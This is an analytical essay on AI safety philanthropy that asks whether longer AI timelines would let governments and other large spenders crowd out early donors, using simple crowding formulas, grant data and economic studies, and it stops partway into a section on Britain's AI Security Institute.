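# Would slower AI progress crowd out early AI safety donors?

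## The argument that slow progress brings in larger spenders

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and test the systems for dangerous abilities. Policy researchers work on what governments and companies should do about the technology. Governments now fund a good deal of this work and AI companies run their own safety teams, but until about 2020 nearly all the grants came from private donors.

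AI safety had few early donors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study the danger from AI, depended on a small group of individuals led by the investor Peter Thiel. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute in 2015. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It started a programme on AI risk in 2016 and quickly became the largest funder. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. The other large donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This report calls these people and funds the early safety donors. Outside spenders are the governments, AI companies, science funders and general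 foundations that pay for safety work for reasons of their own.

Most early safety donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Its members put unusual weight on what would have happened without a gift. Campos and Schiff illustrate this with a researcher, Alice, who wins a grant to study a question that ten other teams are already working on. Her results may be excellent, but the grant has achieved little if the other teams would have found them anyway. Donors argue about real grants in the same way. Critics of the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017 say it sped up a dangerous technology, and defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money from someone else.

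Alice's grant has a low marginal value, meaning that one more dollar does little good given what everyone is already spending. Crowding is a fall in marginal value caused by others funding the same work.

How much crowding a donor should expect depends partly on the timeline, which is the time until AI can do all AI research and development by itself. Progress could become very fast after that point, and safety work matters most in the critical period, the months or years around it. A short timeline ends around 2027, a medium one around 2035 and a long one around 2045. The question here is whether a dollar from an early safety donor would achieve less on a medium or long timeline than on a short one. Informed forecasters disagree by decades about which timeline is right, but this comparison doesn't depend on the answer.

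### The argument in steps

The case for answering yes runs as follows.

1. Returns to safety spending diminish. Donors fund the best people and projects they can find, so each further dollar goes to something a little worse, or to a problem that somebody has already half solved.
2. Slow progress gives institutions time to respond. A government needs years to notice a danger, argue about it, pass a budget and hire staff. More years also mean more chances of a warning shot, a visible AI incident short of catastrophe that could move politicians or the public to act.
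3. These institutions have budgets that dwarf those of the early donors, so a small share of their money would multiply the field's total.
4. On a long timeline, then, a donor's dollar lands on top of a much larger pile and achieves less.

The crowding ratio is the marginal value of a donor's dollar on a long timeline divided by its marginal value on a short one. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that an extra dollar achieves half as much if progress is slow.

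Few people in the field dispute step 1. Step 3 needs more care because it concerns what institutions could spend, while the conclusion depends on what they actually spend. For example, the US National Science Foundation had a research budget of about $8 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. Its programme on safe AI systems was worth $20 million over those two years, about an eighth of one percent of the budget, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million.

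The move from step 3 to step 4 also depends on an unstated premise, that outside spenders buy roughly what an early donor would have bought. If a ministry pays for tests of whether AI can hack a power grid, and a donor pays for research on whether AI systems deceive their developers, the ministry's millions barely change the value of the donor's dollar. Substitutability is the share of an outside dollar, from 0 to 1, that does what the early donor's dollar would have done. Someone who accepts all four steps can still think crowding is mild if they think substitutability is low.

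### Early versions

Effective altruists were already debating when to do safety work in 2014. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) warned that people working long before a danger arrives are nearsighted. They may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do something that mainstream AI researchers were going to do anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done too early had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early effort spent on building the movement or correcting its course could be worth ten times as much. The next day, a reader replied with an early version of the crowding argument. If AI might come in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after year 20, then one person's work is a larger fraction of the total in the 10-year case.

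Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built this into a model. He compared a unit of work aimed at AI arriving soon (within 20 years) with a unit aimed at AI arriving later (20 to 70 years out), and wrote the ratio of their values as a product of three other ratios:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total resources for later ÷ total resources for soon)

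The last ratio accounts for crowding. It is based on the assumption that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to the total. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed a value for each term. The median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By this estimate, work aimed at early AI is roughly three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI, even though the same people thought early AI much less likely.

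The probability term drops out because the question is conditional, and the relevance term concerns nearsightedness, which is a separate matter. Only the guess about resources remains. A tenfold difference in resources implies a crowding ratio of 0.1, which would be a very large effect. However, only five people guessed, and their answers were 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30. The lowest implies a ratio of about 0.7 and the highest about 0.03, so the model's result depends mostly on what one already believes about future spending. Also, "soon" in 2015 meant before 2035, which now includes the short timeline and reaches the medium one, so the tenfold guess applies today, if at all, to 2045.

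Cotton-Barratt ran a second model in which early work attracts more work, so an extra one percent of effort today leaves the total one percent higher permanently. In this model, the later problem was about 50% more valuable to work on. He thought the truth lay between the two models. The second model matters for donors because early gifts cause some of the outside spending. A grant that leads a government to set up a research programme is more valuable on a long timeline, because the programme has more years to run, while a grant for the research itself is less valuable.

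### Neglectedness and its rivals

This argument is now usually called neglectedness. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists it among the reasons to act on short timelines. If AI comes soon, fewer people will get the chance to work on safety, so each contributes more, and the few who already take that possibility seriously have outsized influence. He also argues that people can predict the near future better, that anyone who thinks the overall danger is low should expect much of it to come from unusually fast scenarios, and that it is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse.

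Delaney also lists considerations that favor longer timelines. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years. Some projects, such as negotiating international agreements or growing a movement, need many steps in sequence. A later US administration may be more open to regulation, and the best futures may be easier to reach if society has time to prepare. He finds it hard to say what all the considerations add up to, and the list alone probably can't settle it because he doesn't weight them.

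A related argument is that work for a short timeline should come first because it has to happen now, while work for a long timeline can be done later if there is time. This is reasonable advice for a researcher choosing this year's project, but it works less well for a donor, because money held back for a long timeline is the money that crowding would devalue. Whether a donor should wait then depends on whether the invested money grows faster than crowding reduces its value.

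### Forethought's answer for funders

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough note that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026 to invite discussion, accepts most of the argument above. It says that by 2035 or 2045, governments, philanthropists and other institutions will have had longer to become aware of the risk of an AI takeover and to raise their spending. It adds that long timelines probably go with a slower critical period, since whatever makes AI research hard enough to delay full automation also slows progress afterwards. Institutions could therefore mobilise more money even after the critical period has begun. The note also allows that in 2045 the present AI safety community may be rich and yet "lack great opportunities to spend that money".

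They nevertheless conclude that funders who want to prevent a takeover should focus on timelines nearer 2035. They think people who can do useful research or policy work immediately should focus on shorter timelines.

The difference comes from absorptive capacity, meaning how much money a field can spend well in a given time. An experienced researcher can start on a short-timeline project tomorrow, but a fund with billions of dollars can't spend it well that quickly, because new organisations take time to set up and new researchers take time to train. Many early safety donors and people around them hold stakes in AI companies, so Forethought expects that on a short timeline the community would be wealthy but unable to spend most of its wealth in time. A longer timeline eases this problem. If the critical period is slow, AI systems at about human level might also do safety research under reliable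 control for a while. A donor could then pay for as many of these equally skilled workers as the budget allows, without having to recruit anyone.

This is a good reply to the simple version of the neglectedness argument, which treats a short timeline as one where money is scarce. Outside money may be scarce on a short timeline, but total money may not be, relative to the projects that can use it by the deadline. The point has grown stronger since the note was written in January, because almost two years remained before the end of 2027 then and about one remains now. It applies most to large funds, though. Someone with $50,000 to give can probably still find a small project that needs it this year, unless the big funders have so few options that they have already funded everything good.

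### What the future is worth on each timeline

Forethought also separates two ways a donor can do good. One is to reduce the risk of takeover. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other is to improve the future if there is no takeover, for instance by making it harder for a small group to seize power with the help of AI. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

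The timeline affects both terms in both products. Arguments about neglectedness cover only how much risk a donor can remove, not how much the rescued future is worth. Mia and Will estimated that worth by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding a takeover and on success in the rows above it.

| Probability | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
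| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough power with people of good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| No failure of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

A future without takeover is therefore worth 1.29 times as much on a 2035 timeline as on a 2027 one by Mia's figures, and 1.54 times as much by Will's. Compared with a 2045 timeline, 2035 is worth 1.93 times as much by Mia's figures and 1.58 times by Will's. (Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.157, which would bring the 1.93 down to about 1.75.) The 2027 value is lower mainly because a few people might take control during a very fast transition. For 2045, the main reason is the growing chance that China or another authoritarian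 state leads in AI. The argument depends heavily on this premise, but there is rather little defence of it.

These figures don't include crowding, but they help show how much crowding would matter. Suppose a dollar removes less takeover risk on a 2035 timeline than on a 2027 one. The 2035 dollar would still do more good if it removed at least 78 percent as much risk by Mia's figures, or 65 percent by Will's. On a 2045 timeline, the same figures make the future worth only 0.67 or 0.98 times the 2027 one, so its value wouldn't offset any loss from crowding.

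The estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest. Forethought calls several of the inputs "illegible guesses", and the two authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have ranked the short timeline highest. Their probabilities for good enough values differ by a factor of more than three. The model's structure is still useful, as is the rough finding that both authors thought 2035 the best of the three dates despite disagreeing about the levels.

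The note tentatively favors long timelines for gifts that aim to improve the future. Takeover is less likely on long timelines, partly because outside spenders will have put more money into preventing it, so an improvement is more likely to matter. In this case, other people's spending raises the value of a donor's dollar. The authors do not know whether improvements get easier or harder to achieve with time. They expect donors to understand the problem better but have less influence over AI projects, particularly if governments take the projects over.

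### The money so far

The field's early budgets were small. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives $1.75 million for 2014, when two organisations did almost all the work, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. It forecasts $10.5 million for 2017, described as "a very loose guess"; later overviews often quote about $9 million for that year. The next widely used figure comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. It estimates that effective altruist funders spent about $40 million on AI risk in 2019, a tenth of their $416 million total.

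These numbers don't form a reliable growth curve because they were calculated in different ways. AI Impacts tried to count money in the year the work took place. 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because they are large and irregular, and added a guess for everyone else. The choice of method can affect the totals more than growth does. Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety alone came to $43 million in 2017, four times the AI Impacts forecast for the whole field. Most of that was a single grant to OpenAI, made a month after the forecast.

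A dataset compiled in 2026 lists 79 itemised grants and programme budgets worth $764 million. About $128 million falls in 2014 to 2019, just under $60 million in 2020 and 2021, $242 million in 2022 and 2023, and $335 million between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026. Government money overtakes philanthropy around 2023. The largest public entries are $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, with smaller sums from Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union.

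If that is right, outside spenders arrived within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, well before anyone could call the timeline long. That would support step 2 of the argument, and suggest that institutions need less time than is assumed there. But the evidence for the crossover is weaker than it looks. The dataset lists several government programmes at their announced budgets, including a five-year Canadian programme and a four-year Australian one, whereas most of the philanthropic entries are grants already made. Over the whole period, philanthropists still spent more than governments, about $415 million compared with $339 million. The philanthropic total is also too low, because it includes only $177 million of itemised grants from Open Philanthropy, whose own annual totals for AI safety add up to about $305 million.

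Other omissions have the opposite effect. The dataset's grant total excludes about $268 million of venture capital in companies that sell AI safety and security products. It also has no figure for what AI companies spend on salaries and computing power for their own safety teams. AI Impacts included company researchers, at roughly $300,000 each, but left out anyone who worked on verifying, auditing or explaining AI systems without thinking of it as AI safety. 80,000 Hours excluded donors who do not present their giving as effective altruism. Some of the uncounted work must have overlapped with what the early donors were funding, so the early totals probably make those donors look more alone than they were.

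## How other people's spending changes the value of a donor's money

Outside spending lowers the value of a donor's dollar only so far as it does the donor's work. Write D for what the early safety donors spend, X for what outside spenders spend, and s for substitutability. The effective spending on the donor's kind of work is then

E = D + sX

and the marginal value of one more dollar is proportional to E to the power −h. The exponent h says how fast returns diminish. If h is 0 they don't diminish at all, and if h is 1, doubling the effective spending halves the value of the next dollar. Dividing the long-timeline value by the short-timeline value gives

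crowding ratio = (E on the short timeline ÷ E on the long timeline) to the power h

Suppose early donors spend 1 unit on either timeline, while outside spenders spend 1 unit on a short timeline and 10 on a long one, and h is 1. If an outside dollar does exactly what a donor's dollar would have done (s = 1), effective spending is 2 on the short timeline and 11 on the long one, so the crowding ratio is 0.18. If s is 0.3, effective spending is 1.3 and 4, and the ratio is 0.33. If s is 0, outside money adds nothing to effective spending and the ratio is 1. The table adds a lower value of s and two slower rates of diminishing returns.

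| Substitutability (s) | E, short timeline | E, long timeline | Ratio if h = 0.5 | Ratio if h = 0.7 | Ratio if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The ratio falls quickly at first. With h at 1, it drops to 0.55 even if each outside dollar is only a tenth as useful for the donor's purposes as the donor's own, because there are ten outside dollars for each donor dollar. So a sceptic about crowding has to show that almost none of the outside money can overlap with the donor's, or that there is much less of it than in this example. Pointing out that governments mostly fund other things isn't enough.

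### How fast returns diminish

Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption amounts to h = 1. It suits a problem whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of a thousand, because each doubling of effort is then about equally likely to be the one that solves it. He warned that his results depended quite a bit on this assumption, which fails when the size of the problem is known. If everyone agreed that a defence against some attack would cost $100 million to build, and outsiders had already put up $90 million, the next $10 million would be worth more than the first $10 million.

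Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer made another guess at h in their 2022 model of how fast donors should spend. They assumed that yearly safety research output grows with spending to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget yields 23 percent more research. That implies an h of 0.7. For influence over AI developers, they used an exponent of 0.2, which implies an h of 0.8. Their 90 percent ranges for h run from about 0.4 to 0.9 for research and 0.5 to 0.9 for influence, so they thought h was probably a little below 1. These figures were their own guesses, based partly on the rule of thumb that a fifth of spending produces most of the results.

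### What an outside dollar might be worth

AI safety has no good estimates of s. Global health has some for a related quantity, because GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has to consider what would have happened without its money. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) examines a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs during the rainy season. In Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, GiveWell thought there was a 20 percent chance that one of the two big international malaria funders would pay if it didn't. In Togo it put the chance at 65 percent. It also estimated that displaced money would do about 14 percent as much good per dollar elsewhere as in the malaria programme if it came from the Global Fund, an international health fund, and about 5 percent as much if it came from a government.

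If all the displaced money is Global Fund money, a grant in Sokoto keeps 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 83 percent of its face value, and one in Togo keeps 44 percent. This displacement alone would make a grant in Togo about half as valuable as one in Sokoto. GiveWell's full estimates differ by more, at 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo, so other differences between the two places also matter.

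Suppose ordinary government spending on AI safety is worth as little relative to a careful donor's spending as ordinary government spending is relative to this malaria programme. Then s is 0.05, and the crowding ratio in the example above is 0.7. With the Global Fund's 14 percent, the ratio is 0.48. I would be wary of applying either number to AI safety, because a health ministry pays for hospitals and salaries of every kind, while a government AI institute may hire the very people a donor would have funded. GiveWell's probabilities are also rough. When a reader asked why it had chosen 20 percent and not 5 or 80, a staff member replied that the estimates are "necessarily subjective guesses".

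GiveWell's question also shows something the formula leaves out, which is that outside spenders react. Let r be the number of outside dollars that a donor's dollar brings in, or, if r is negative, drives away. The value of the donor's dollar becomes

(1 + sr) × E to the power −h

GiveWell calls the negative case fungibility and the positive case leverage. In one of its invented examples, a $10 million vaccination grant frees a government to spend its own $10 million on something less useful. In another, a $20 million treatment programme leads a drug company to donate $3 million of medicine, so r is 0.15. A long timeline probably makes both cases more common, because more ministries might have paid for a project anyway and a well-placed gift could persuade more of them to join in.

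### Outside money that makes a gift more useful

In the cases discussed so far, more outside money reduces the value of each donor dollar. It increases that value when outside and donor spending are complements, as when one pays for a laboratory and the other for its instruments.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes several grants for work that would be worth much less if no regulator could use it. The organisation, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, directed a little over $1 million to five projects. It gave $500,000 to FAR.AI, a safety research group, to develop tests of whether AI models manipulate people, and $200,000 to Apart Research for related work. Both sets of tests were meant for the European Union's AI Office, which gained the power to enforce rules on the most advanced models in August 2026. Another $63,000 went to a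 coalition whose standard format for test results has been adopted by the US federal testing centre.

The formula can include this effect by multiplying the value of a donor's dollar by X to the power c, where c measures how strongly outside money raises that value. If c is 0.3, a tenfold increase in outside spending doubles the value of the donor's dollar before accounting for crowding. With s = 0.3 and h = 1, the crowding ratio then rises from 0.33 to 0.65. With s = 0.1, it rises from 0.55 to 1.1, and the donor is slightly better off on the long timeline. Nobody knows c, and it must differ greatly from one gift to another. It is presumably near zero for a gift to a theorist who would work the same way whether or not governments took an interest.

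The European example also suggests that some complements don't last. According to Founders Pledge, the public testing bodies are small teams that have to rely on outside expertise to carry out their basic duties. A donor can pay for that expertise now, but on a long timeline the agencies may get enough money to pay for it themselves, and the same grant would then become a substitute for public spending. A gift that protects an agency from being closed or helps several agencies share results probably stays complementary for longer, because closing a larger agency would lose more work and larger agencies have more results to share.

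### Outside money on the other side

Some outside spenders oppose what safety donors want. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, a post for people who own shares in leading AI companies, puts safety advocates' spending on US policy at only about $10 million a year, while people in the AI industry had announced plans to spend more than $100 million against regulation. The post argues that growth in the industry would enrich both sides, so each dollar may buy less influence if a donor waits for shares to rise.

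Opponents' spending can lower the value of a gift much as crowding does, although it isn't crowding because the money funds different work. In a crude model where each side's influence equals its share of all the money spent, if both sides spend $10 million, another $1 million raises the safety side's share by 2.4 percentage points. If the opponents spend $100 million instead, it adds only 0.8 points. The extra million also adds just 0.8 points if the opponents spend only $1 million, because the safety side already has most of the influence. A donor's money adds the most influence when the two sides spend about the same amount, so the industry's first few million dollars made safety lobbying more valuable, before further spending reduced its value.

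Cook and Corlouer reached a similar conclusion by guesswork. They assumed that in 2022 a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence over AI developers as it had in 2015, and that competition would eventually reduce that to 2 percent.

### Does the money follow the calendar or the technology?

The example assumed ten times as much outside money on a long timeline, but nothing so far supports that number. The actual ratio depends on what causes institutions to spend. If they spend more as time passes, because officials need time to read reports and staff turn over slowly, eighteen extra years make a large difference. If they respond to what AI can visibly do, the difference may be small, because the same alarming systems would prompt the spending on a short timeline too, only sooner.

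Founders Pledge takes the second view, arguing that sufficiently capable models force governments to act whatever the politics. Its main evidence is an order President Trump signed in June 2026 that told federal agencies to evaluate advanced models for hacking ability before release. By then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos could break into computer networks on its own. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of the funding platform Manifund, reaches a similar view based on the size of the industry. It puts spending on AI at 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety, so safety funding would grow with the industry even if that ratio stayed constant, and it expects the ratio to improve "as people wake up".

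Public attention alone seems less effective at bringing in donors. One reader of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* had expected far more donors after leading AI scientists and executives warned of extinction in a 2023 open letter, but thought they had never really appeared. Another replied that the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor, had hidden the growth, though neither gave figures.

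Institutions that follow the technology still follow it late. A simple lag model shows what difference that makes. Suppose each level of AI capability would eventually draw out a proportional level of outside spending, and that spending moves toward this level with a delay of four years:

rate of change of X = (kC − X) ÷ 4

Here C is capability, k converts capability into dollars, and time is in years. Let capability climb in a straight line from zero to the critical level over T years, with outside spending also starting at zero. When the critical capability arrives, spending has reached this fraction of the level it is moving toward:

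1 − (4 ÷ T) × (1 − e to the power −T/4)

The fraction is 30 percent if the climb takes 3 years and 74 percent if it takes 15, so outside spending at the critical moment is about 2.5 times as high on the slower path. Replacing 10 with 2.5 in the earlier example, with h still at 1, gives a crowding ratio of 0.57 for s = 1 and 0.74 for s = 0.3.

The four-year delay is only an illustration. With a delay of two years, the slower path has 1.8 times as much outside money, and with eight years it has 3.3 times as much. No delay can push the multiple above 5, the ratio of 15 years to 3. Starting above zero also narrows the gap, which matters because both the technology and the budgets already exist. If capability starts halfway to the critical level and outside spending starts at a quarter of its eventual level, the fractions become 53 and 86 percent. A tenfold difference requires something besides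 the delay, such as a richer world or a slow cultural change that happens regardless of AI capability.

There is one important exception. The figures above are yearly rates of spending at the moment of arrival, whereas research piles up. Over the whole climb, total outside spending is about 14 times as high on the 15-year path as on the 3-year path. For a question that stays answered once somebody has answered it, the total is the better measure, and the tenfold example looks reasonable. For lobbying, or tests of the newest models, what others spend at the time matters more. The same timeline can thus crowd a donor's research grants heavily and policy grants only mildly. Even research loses some relevance as the technology changes. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1 and 30 percent of work on today's language models would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050. (AGI, artificial general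 intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities across the board.)

Slow progress brings in larger spenders only if it is steady enough to keep them interested. A long timeline could also result from an AI slump, in which capability stops rising. Politicians might then conclude that the people worried about AI had been wrong, and cut safety budgets. Early donors would lose money too, since *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* suggests that most of the safety community's wealth, apart from Dustin Moskovitz's, is in Anthropic and other AI companies. If h = 1 and a slump halved both D and X from their short-timeline levels, a dollar from a donor who still had money to give would be worth twice as much as on the short timeline.

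### Money spent now and money saved

A donor who invests until 2040 has to find something the large spenders have missed. Giving in 2026 funds the work before they do, but they may later repeat it. If a government laboratory would have made the same discovery in 2038, a 2026 grant brings it forward by twelve years. That may be useful, but less so than funding a discovery that nobody else would have made in time.

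On the other hand, early work may steer later spending, which in the formula means raising s, so that more of each outside dollar goes to what the donor thinks important. This benefits only the donor who steers, since later donors find the field more crowded. Raising s by a small amount adds effective spending in proportion to X, so its value is proportional to X × E^(−h). With s = 0.3 and h = 1, the original example gives 1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77 on the short timeline and 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 on the long one. A gift that steers is then worth about 3.3 times as much if progress is slow, while an ordinary gift is worth a third as much. This assumes that a given gift shifts a large budget by as many percentage points as a small one, an assumption that favors steering.

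Early donations might steer later work and funding in several ways. Ord, in his essay for the Global Priorities Project, allowed that some specialist research should come early because it could make the subject respectable and so attract mainstream academics. *We need unhobbled donors* stresses the power to set the agenda, including what advocacy groups fight for and whether AI safety stays nonpartisan. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* describes early gifts as a way to influence later ones, and cites the limited US Civil Rights Act of 1957, which set precedents for the far stronger acts of 1964 and 1965. That example was selected from the successes, and estimating how often small programmes grow would also require counting those that didn't.

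How long the steering lasts matters even more. Cook and Corlouer guessed that influence over AI developers fades by about a quarter a year, a half-life of 2.8 years. At that rate, 47 percent remains after 3 years and only 2 percent after 15, and the advantage of 3.3 becomes a ratio of 0.16. A donor who hopes to steer on a long timeline therefore needs to pay for things that persist, such as a statute or a well-run institution, rather than relationships with current officials.

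Early gifts can also make later money easier to spend. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. If a larger field can find good uses for more money, its returns diminish more slowly, which benefits everyone who gives later. In the s = 0.3 example, lowering h from 1 to 0.7 in the long timeline would raise the value of a dollar there by about half.

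Waiting, however, gives a donor time to learn. A reader of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* illustrated the value of this with invented numbers. Suppose $1 for a favourite cause now does as much good as $1.70 for the same cause in a year. By then the donor may have found a better cause, so $1.40 of uncommitted money might do just as much good. The donor should therefore wait if the expected return on the money is above 40 percent, whereas without the learning it would have to be above 70 percent. Shares in an AI company might exceed either threshold in a good year, but such a year would also make other donors richer.

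### Models of how fast to spend

Two attempts to calculate the best spending schedule are useful here, largely for the way they treat other people's money.

Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should invest and give, built the simpler model. It treats all AI safety donors as one fund with a fixed amount of capital. Once a decade, the fund decides how much to spend on research and invests the rest. It doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If the fund hasn't paid for enough research by then, everyone dies. Otherwise, it benefits from its remaining capital, with diminishing returns. With a median arrival date around 2050, the fund's spending should peak at about 3 percent of its capital a year. If the median is a decade away, it should spend 5 percent a year in that decade. If the median is a century away, it should spend nothing for fifty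 years and then about 1 percent a year.

Short timelines do justify faster spending, but the model leaves out spending by outsiders, so we can't use it to determine whether short timelines make a donor's money more valuable relative to theirs. It also assumes that any amount of money can instantly be turned into research, which removes the limit that led Forethought to advise large funders to aim at 2035.

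Cook and Corlouer's model is more complex. A single funder starts with about $4 billion and divides each year's spending between research and influence. Both erode over time, and both affect how prepared the world is. The chance of a good outcome rises along an S-shaped curve as preparedness improves. If safety is hard, the funder should spend about 35 percent of its capital a year during the 2020s if AGI is likely around 2030, or about 8 percent if it is likely around 2040. Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3 percent and concluded that donors should be giving much faster in nearly every case.

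They said outside research was probably the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. They reasoned that the funder can ignore outsiders who do little, but that if outsiders do a great deal, which is extreme crowding, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. They added that the funder's real task may be to bring about this second case, which would make a low crowding ratio a sign that early donors had succeeded.

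The model also has an optional "fire alarm", a moment shortly before AGI when everyone learns that it is close. The funder then rushes to spend, but Cook and Corlouer guessed that it could spend only about a tenth of its money in the half year available. They also expected late research spending to have poor returns, because the useful work would be in the hands of a few people inside secure laboratories. They set the exponent at 0.05 instead of 0.3, so ten times as much money would buy only 12 percent more research. If that is right, a surge of outside money during the critical period would be a poor substitute for early money and would barely reduce its value. Forethought's suggestion that donors could then hire thousands of AI researchers implies that late money would be more useful than this. Cook and Corlouer's main results leave the alarm out, so neither of their guesses affects the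 recommended spending rates.

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, thought the approach roughly right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. His first objection was that someone who controls only part of it has to consider how other funders will respond, which makes the problem a game. He also found errors that he thought large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable. One was that the relative value of spending before and after the fire alarm depended on the units of money. Half a million dollars is 0.5 in millions and 500 in thousands. Lowering the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 gives a larger result for 0.5 but a smaller one for 500, so changing the units turns a penalty for late spending into a bonus. Cook accepted the point about units and proposed a fix, but replied that the main results had no spending after the alarm. He defended the assumption of a single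 funder as a fair approximation because people in the field share a goal.

That defence works better for early donors than for outside spenders, who have their own goals. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studied funders who pay for the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, impatient funders do all the early spending and leave the later spending to patient ones. Across a range of settings, Trammell found that patient funders invest all their money for long periods. Safety donors may face the reverse. Governments start spending late because they are slow to notice the problem, however impatient they are, so early donors should cover the years before then.

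Giving earlier is risky when the timeline is uncertain. Cook later compared a schedule designed for AGI around 2027 with one designed for about 2039. Using the late schedule when AGI came early lost 16 percent of the achievable value, while using the early schedule when AGI came late lost 26 percent. This conflicts with the claim in *We need unhobbled donors* that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. But the 26 percent figure assumes the funder has run out of money and nobody else steps in. If outside spenders arrive by the 2030s, spending too early does less harm, and crowding becomes a reason to give now.

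### What economists mean by crowding out

Economists use the term "crowding out" for a different effect, in which people give less to a charity after the government gives it money. That is a change in the amount of private giving, D, while the crowding ratio concerns the value of each dollar. The two can move in opposite directions. If donors withdrew a dollar from the same work for every dollar the government gave, economists would call the crowding out perfect, but effective spending would be unchanged and the next donor's dollar would be worth as much as before. If donors didn't reduce their giving, economists would find no crowding out, and the crowding ratio would be at its lowest.

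The usual economic theory of crowding out is that people give less to a charity with a government grant because they feel they have already given through their taxes. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) tested this against the possibility that charities with a grant stop asking for donations. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, mostly providers of social services, housing and food.

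A plain comparison misleads here, because a hurricane brings a homeless shelter both more grants and more gifts. Indeed, when Andreoni and Payne simply related donations to grants, the grants seemed to raise donations slightly. They therefore looked for things that change a charity's grants without directly changing what donors feel, and used the seniority of the state's members of Congress. For fundraising they used the charity's debts and its spending on premises. From these they estimated three effects:

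- An extra $1,000 in grants lowers private donations by $757.
- It also lowers spending on fundraising by $141.
- Each dollar of fundraising brings in about $5.64 of donations.

Multiplying the second figure by the third gives a loss of about $798 from reduced fundraising, which is more than the total fall in donations of $757. Apart from this effect, donors if anything gave about $41 more. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, with a total fall of $727.) The standard error on the $757 is $295, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about $180 to more than the grant itself. When the sample includes environmental charities, the estimate rises to $1,262.

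Most other studies find smaller effects. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a review of the evidence, reports that estimates outside the laboratory are usually small and sometimes show government money attracting donations. One of the better-designed studies compared successful and unsuccessful applicants among 5,000 British charities that sought National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. The grants did not displace other income, and medium-sized charities gained a little. *Government support and charitable donations*, a meta-analysis, finds a negative relationship in about two-thirds of earlier estimates.

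Andreoni and Payne's work suggests that a safety nonprofit that wins a government contract may stop asking its old donors for money, even though it could use more. An early donor who takes the lack of requests to mean that the field has enough money would overestimate the crowding out.

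## Britain's AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

Britain is the best test so far of whether governments pay for AI safety because time has passed or because AI has become alarming. Within three and a half years, its government put £100 million into AI safety, planned to let the yearly budget decline, and then raised it sharply.

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests the most capable AI models for abilities such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and researches how to keep such models under control.

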